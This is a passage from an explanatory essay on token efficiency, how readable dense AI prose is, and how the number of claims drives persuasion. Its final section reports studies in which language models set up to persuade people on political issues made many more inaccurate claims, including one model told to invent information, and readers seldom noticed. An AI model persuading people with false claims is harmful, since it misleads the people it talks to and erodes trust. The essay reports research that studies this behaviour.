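T is the model's average token count, and Tmin and Tmax are the lowest and highest averages in the study. Phi-4 scores 0.86 and Phi-4-reasoning scores 0.35. A weakness of E is that it depends on which other models are in the study. A model with 80 per cent accuracy and an average of 3,000 tokens scores 0.67 if the averages in the study range from 100 to 7,000. Adding a model that averages 14,000 tokens raises the first model's score to 0.80, although its answers haven't changed.

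### Does the content or the length help?

Reasoning tokens may help because of their content, such as intermediate results that the model can use later. They may also help because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. If extra computation were the only benefit, the same number of filler tokens would help just as much.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared how often longer and shorter attempts at the same mathematics problem were right when both followed the same plan. They had each of 25 models attempt the same problem many times, then paired attempts with matching plans where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. An LLM judge read the attempts with the numbers hidden and decided whether the plans matched. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the check.

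| Models | Gain from longer attempts, first judge (points) | Gain, second judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference. The result for the last group depends on the judge. Some of these models did gain from length on an easier set of word problems, with Mistral 7B gaining 7.9 points.

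Matching attempts by plan removes much of the confounding by difficulty that affects ordinary comparisons of short and long answers. Before matching, one small Qwen model's longer attempts were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation disappeared after matching, so the attempts had probably been longer because the problem was harder for the model.

Another model, which was not told which attempts were right, then labelled what the longer attempts had added. Restating and elaborating were never associated with whether the longer attempt in a pair won or lost, but checking a result was, most clearly for the DeepSeek models.

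Wang and Reid also rewrote reasoning in short and long versions with the same facts and steps, hid the numbers, and had models complete the answer. The longer versions usually improved accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 points when the LLM judge had confirmed that the content matched. In a related experiment with six models, padding the short version with fluent text that contained no reasoning barely changed accuracy, while a fuller explanation of about the same length as the padded text gained 2 to 25 points. The supplied text is unlike what a model would write for itself, so the sizes of these effects are less reliable than the finding that padding didn't help.

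Matching by plan also excludes pairs in which a model abandons a bad plan halfway and tries another. Switching plans uses more tokens, but it may be why the model gets the right answer. The study therefore shows that spelling out the same plan at greater length gains little, not that models should think less.

### Is token efficiency a capability?

There is a good argument that token efficiency is a measure of model quality. A programmer who opens the right file first has less to write down than one who searches ten, and the same should hold for a model. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on the Intelligence Index with 10.3 million tokens, while the medians in its price range are a score of 44 and 65.4 million tokens. The two medians may come from different models, but a strong model on its lowest setting apparently scores about as well as a typical one while using about a sixth of the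 tokens.

Developers can also train a model to use fewer tokens without making it better at solving problems. Fireworks wanted K3's coding ability at a lower cost, but found that turning down the effort setting reduced quality too much. After more than 50 training experiments, it released Ember-1, a version of K3 that it says matches the original's quality with 40 per cent fewer tokens. Fireworks also reports that, across seven benchmarks and two customers' traffic, Ember-1 used 35 to 50 per cent less reasoning without losing accuracy. Fireworks sells Ember-1, so these claims need independent testing. Wang and Reid's results make them plausible, since Fireworks says it tried to remove unnecessary reasoning while keeping self-correction.

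Other developers report similar savings. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.7 Code*, the model uses about 30 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than Kimi K2.6 and performs better on long coding tasks. Reflection AI trained its open model Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than others of its size. But Marshall (2026) notes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam trails the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents on the command line. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 led the Intelligence Index in early September with 66 points, and Artificial Analysis noted its higher token use.

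Using fewer tokens to reach the same score is a real skill, but a narrow one. A developer can often get a model to answer briefly with one line of instructions, whereas shortening K3's reasoning without losing accuracy took many experiments, possibly over weeks or months. But a model that has learned to stop reasoning sooner may not be able to solve any problems it couldn't solve before.

The causes of the gains from one generation to the next are harder to identify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which arrived together. It also reports that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of a set of computer tasks at about 40 minutes each in simulations, while Sol completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes each. A model that had only learned to leave out unnecessary reasoning could be faster, but we wouldn't expect it to complete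 more tasks.

Evaluators could separate gains in token efficiency from gains in capability by running the old and new models at every effort setting and comparing the highest score each one reaches. A model trained only to shorten its reasoning should match the old model's best score with fewer tokens but not exceed it, which is what Fireworks claims for Ember-1. A more capable model should exceed it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it beat GPT-6 Astra's best score by 5 points.

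## What denser writing does to readers

Readers have to understand a model's answer, however few tokens it uses. Research on how people speak and read gives some reason to doubt that more information per word is an improvement, although it raises an answer's score on claims per token and similar ratios.

### Why people add words they could leave out

English speakers can often choose whether to include the word "that":

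- She kept the letter that soldiers wrote.
- She kept the letter soldiers wrote.

In the shorter version, the reader learns from "soldiers" both that a new clause has begun and who it is about. *Availability-Based Production Predicts Speakers' Real-time Choices of Mandarin Classifiers* (2019) explains a similar example using surprisal, the measure in bits of how unexpected a word is. Suppose a clause follows "the letter" one time in eight, and one such clause in 128 begins with "soldiers". Without "that", the word "soldiers" carries 10 bits, 3 for the new clause and 7 for the choice of word. With "that", the word "that" carries the 3 bits and "soldiers" carries only 7. The total is the same, but the peak is lower and the sentence has fewer bits per word.

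According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers choosing between wordings prefer the one that spreads information more evenly, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding. The hypothesis therefore predicts that they drop "that" more often when the next clause is easy to predict, as it is after "I think". *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction* (Hao and Kaiser, 2025) confirmed this in a large collection of recent conversations.

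The pattern doesn't prove that the extra word helps the listener. Speakers may say "that" to gain time while they find the next word, and the Mandarin study supports this kind of explanation. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect on readers instead, using reading times and people's ratings of sentences. The ratings gave clearer evidence, as people found sentences less acceptable when the information was unevenly spread.

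### Difficult features in model writing

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models overuse features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading.

| Feature | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "reader-patience budget" | The reader can't predict the next word |
| Long dependencies | A verb many words after its subject | The reader has to hold the subject in memory |
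| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | The word order is unusual and an optional cue is missing |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject is a misleading clue to the sentence's structure |

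Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were large, recent models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve of the models held 120 casual chats with a simulated user, the nine large ones worked through 45 coding sessions, and all 14 wrote essays on school assignments, 980 in total.

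The human texts used for comparison were film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine large models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally describe living things. In chat, most models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, strung more nouns together, and more often left out "that" in phrases like "the book I read".

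These baselines are imperfect. The comparison with people on rare word pairs and inanimate subjects comes only from the essays, and an adult journalist might also use rarer word pairs than a teenager. Film dialogue is also an odd match for a chatbot's explanation of whether to rent or buy a home.

In a further test, Clark and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing each model's text with a paraphrase of it. They used translation software to turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said much the same thing without it. For almost all the large models, translation reduced rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Object relatives with "that" became more common, so the models had apparently been leaving out the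 optional word. The changes were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding.

Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the text, so it should cause some reduction. But text from the Llama models changed much less, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The effects grew across the three versions of Olmo, from the raw model to the chat model to the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the big commercial models. This is consistent with reasoning training making a model's prose harder to read, but a technical error gave the reasoning model a different system prompt from the chat model.

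Newer models do not always write in a more difficult style. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap.

Clark and colleagues counted features but did not test whether readers understood the texts. They also worked only in English, with ten chat topics and five code repositories. Research on simplified texts shows why a comprehension test matters. Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* notes that AI can rewrite a passage to get an easier readability score, but it isn't clear whether readers understand the result any better. In *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, second-language readers found simplified versions no easier than the original once the analysis accounted for how well they knew the topic. Adding difficult features could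 still hurt comprehension more than removing them helps, but that would need to be tested on readers.

### Training under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues suspect that the difficult style comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program rewards correct answers and no person has to understand the text. Singhal and colleagues found that training on human preferences tends to make answers longer, so it is a less likely source of compression. A model could learn both habits and write answers that are too long, in sentences that are too compressed.

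To test whether pressure to save tokens can change a model's grammar, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. The reward was

reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0) − λ × tokens

where λ is the penalty per token. The checking program accepted both "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife", but the first is one token shorter. With λ at 0.01, a correct sentence of 9 tokens earns 0.91 and one of 10 tokens earns 0.90. The gap looks trivial, but the training method compares 16 attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average. Once all 16 are correct, length is the only thing that separates them.

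Some runs also included a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If both versions are correct and the shorter one saves Δ tokens, the best possible trade-off between the two penalties is

ln(odds of the short version after training) = ln(odds before training) + λΔ / β

Suppose the original model used each version half the time, and the short one is one token shorter. With β at 0.04, a λ of 0.01 would raise the share of short versions to 56 per cent, and a λ of 0.1 would raise it to 92 per cent. If β is zero, no term in the reward limits the shift toward short versions.

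When β was above zero, the model's preference for short versions rose gradually with the length penalty, λ. When β was zero, any length penalty made the model choose the short version almost every time. For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", it did so in over 98 per cent of correct sentences. Without either penalty, the preference ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the random starting point of the run.

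The habit partly spread to constructions that were not in the training data. The model also began to leave out "that" in phrases such as "sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related constructions, only the possessive changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when β was zero. Passives did not change, and neither did the choice between "to" and "in order to". The original model already nearly always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that preference could hardly increase.

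People use both versions of these constructions, depending on context. The trained model dropped "that" whether or not a reader would expect the next clause. Dropping it before an unexpected clause creates the peaks in information that uniform information density is meant to avoid.

This proof of concept shows that a length penalty can produce such habits in a small model that writes one sentence at a time, but Clark and colleagues could not observe how the large models were trained. Companies that train models to save tokens, as Fireworks did with Ember-1, could check whether the visible answers become harder to read.

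### How much density readers prefer

In an early experiment, *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between summaries of different density. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 news articles with a prompt they called Chain of Density. For each article, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately vague summary of about 70 tokens, then rewrote it four times. Each rewrite added one to three missing entities, such as people, places or organisations, without making the summary longer.

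Four of the researchers then picked the best of the five versions for each article, and GPT-4 rated the versions from 1 to 5:

| Version | Entities per token | First-place votes | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

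Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 0.15 entities per token, because the median vote went to version 3. This is close to the 0.151 they measured in human-written summaries and above the 0.122 of ordinary GPT-4 summaries. Versions 3, 4 and 5 together received 61 per cent of the votes.

Neither figure is strong evidence, since people voting at random would also produce a median of 3 and give 60 per cent of their votes to the last three versions. Each version's share of the votes is more informative. Version 1 got far fewer votes than it would by chance, version 5 got somewhat fewer, and version 2, with a density of 0.129, got the most. So readers wanted more than the vague first version offered, but their preference stopped rising somewhere between about 0.13 and 0.16. The voters had designed the experiment themselves, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often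 than chance, scoring 0.112 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The dense versions became less coherent because GPT-4 had to put unrelated facts in the same sentence. In a summary about a cyberattack on a French television network, GPT-4 fit in new details by combining the attack and the director who confirmed it in one awkward phrase.

In a more recent study, *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles with the same facts, then estimated reading times with a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites had 2.7 per cent fewer words on average, but predicted reading time fell by only 1.2 per cent because the time per word rose by 1.6 per cent. This removed more than half of the saving expected from the lower word count. The more a rewrite shortened the original, the more the time per word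 tended to rise.

The denser text was still slightly quicker to read overall, which suggests that cutting words saves less time than word counts imply, not that it slows readers down. The rewrites used longer and less common words, but these were easier to predict from context, which partly offset the added difficulty. The reading times are also a model's predictions. On texts with real recordings, its typical error was about 8 per cent, much larger than the differences reported here. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random error, but it wouldn't correct a consistent error in how the model predicts people read AI-written prose.

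Real conversations suggest that density matters mainly in combination with length. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, mostly with ChatGPT, looking for users who repeated a request or said they didn't understand an answer. They measured density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. Density alone had no significant relationship with either behaviour. In the financial conversations, however, longer answers went with fewer expressions of confusion when density was low and more when it was high. The health conversations did not show this pattern. The study's method would also miss confused users who gave up.

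Long answers have drawbacks too. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that the student showed understanding, though harder problems may have led to both longer replies and more confusion. Participants in a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), said they valued long answers but tended to scan them, and often missed the chatbot's questions.

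AI-written text isn't always harder to read than human writing. Miletić and Falk, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found that readers perceived scientific passages as clearer after a language model had revised them. In an eye-tracking experiment described in sciencenews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, Microsoft Copilot's imitations of famous authors, including Kierkegaard, seemed less demanding than the originals. Academic prose and Kierkegaard's writing can be simplified more than an ordinary email can.

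### More claims, more influence, less truth

Density can also affect what readers believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to language models set up to change their minds on political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

The researchers used GPT-4o to list every fact-checkable claim in the models' messages, 466,769 in all. To test the counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. That is good agreement for comparing large groups, despite the doubts about claim counts for single answers. The researchers call the number of claims per conversation "information density", but it is a total that doesn't account for length.

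Telling a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or any other strategy tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models with the companies' own training.

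The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. A second GPT-4o model with web search rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings correlated with those of the fact-checkers at 0.84. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent over all conditions. Conversations in these conditions therefore had roughly three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

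False claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because the false claims did not noticeably reduce its influence either.

Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause. The researchers matched AI models against people, including champion debaters. The AI beat coached debaters by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead disappeared.

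Persuasion here rose with the total number of claims rather than the number per word. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, with roughly 2 claims per 100 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, with 3.4 claims per 100, and was less persuasive. But the total can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12.

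Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

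If people who vote on chatbots are no better at spotting errors, their preference for longer answers may partly reward false claims.
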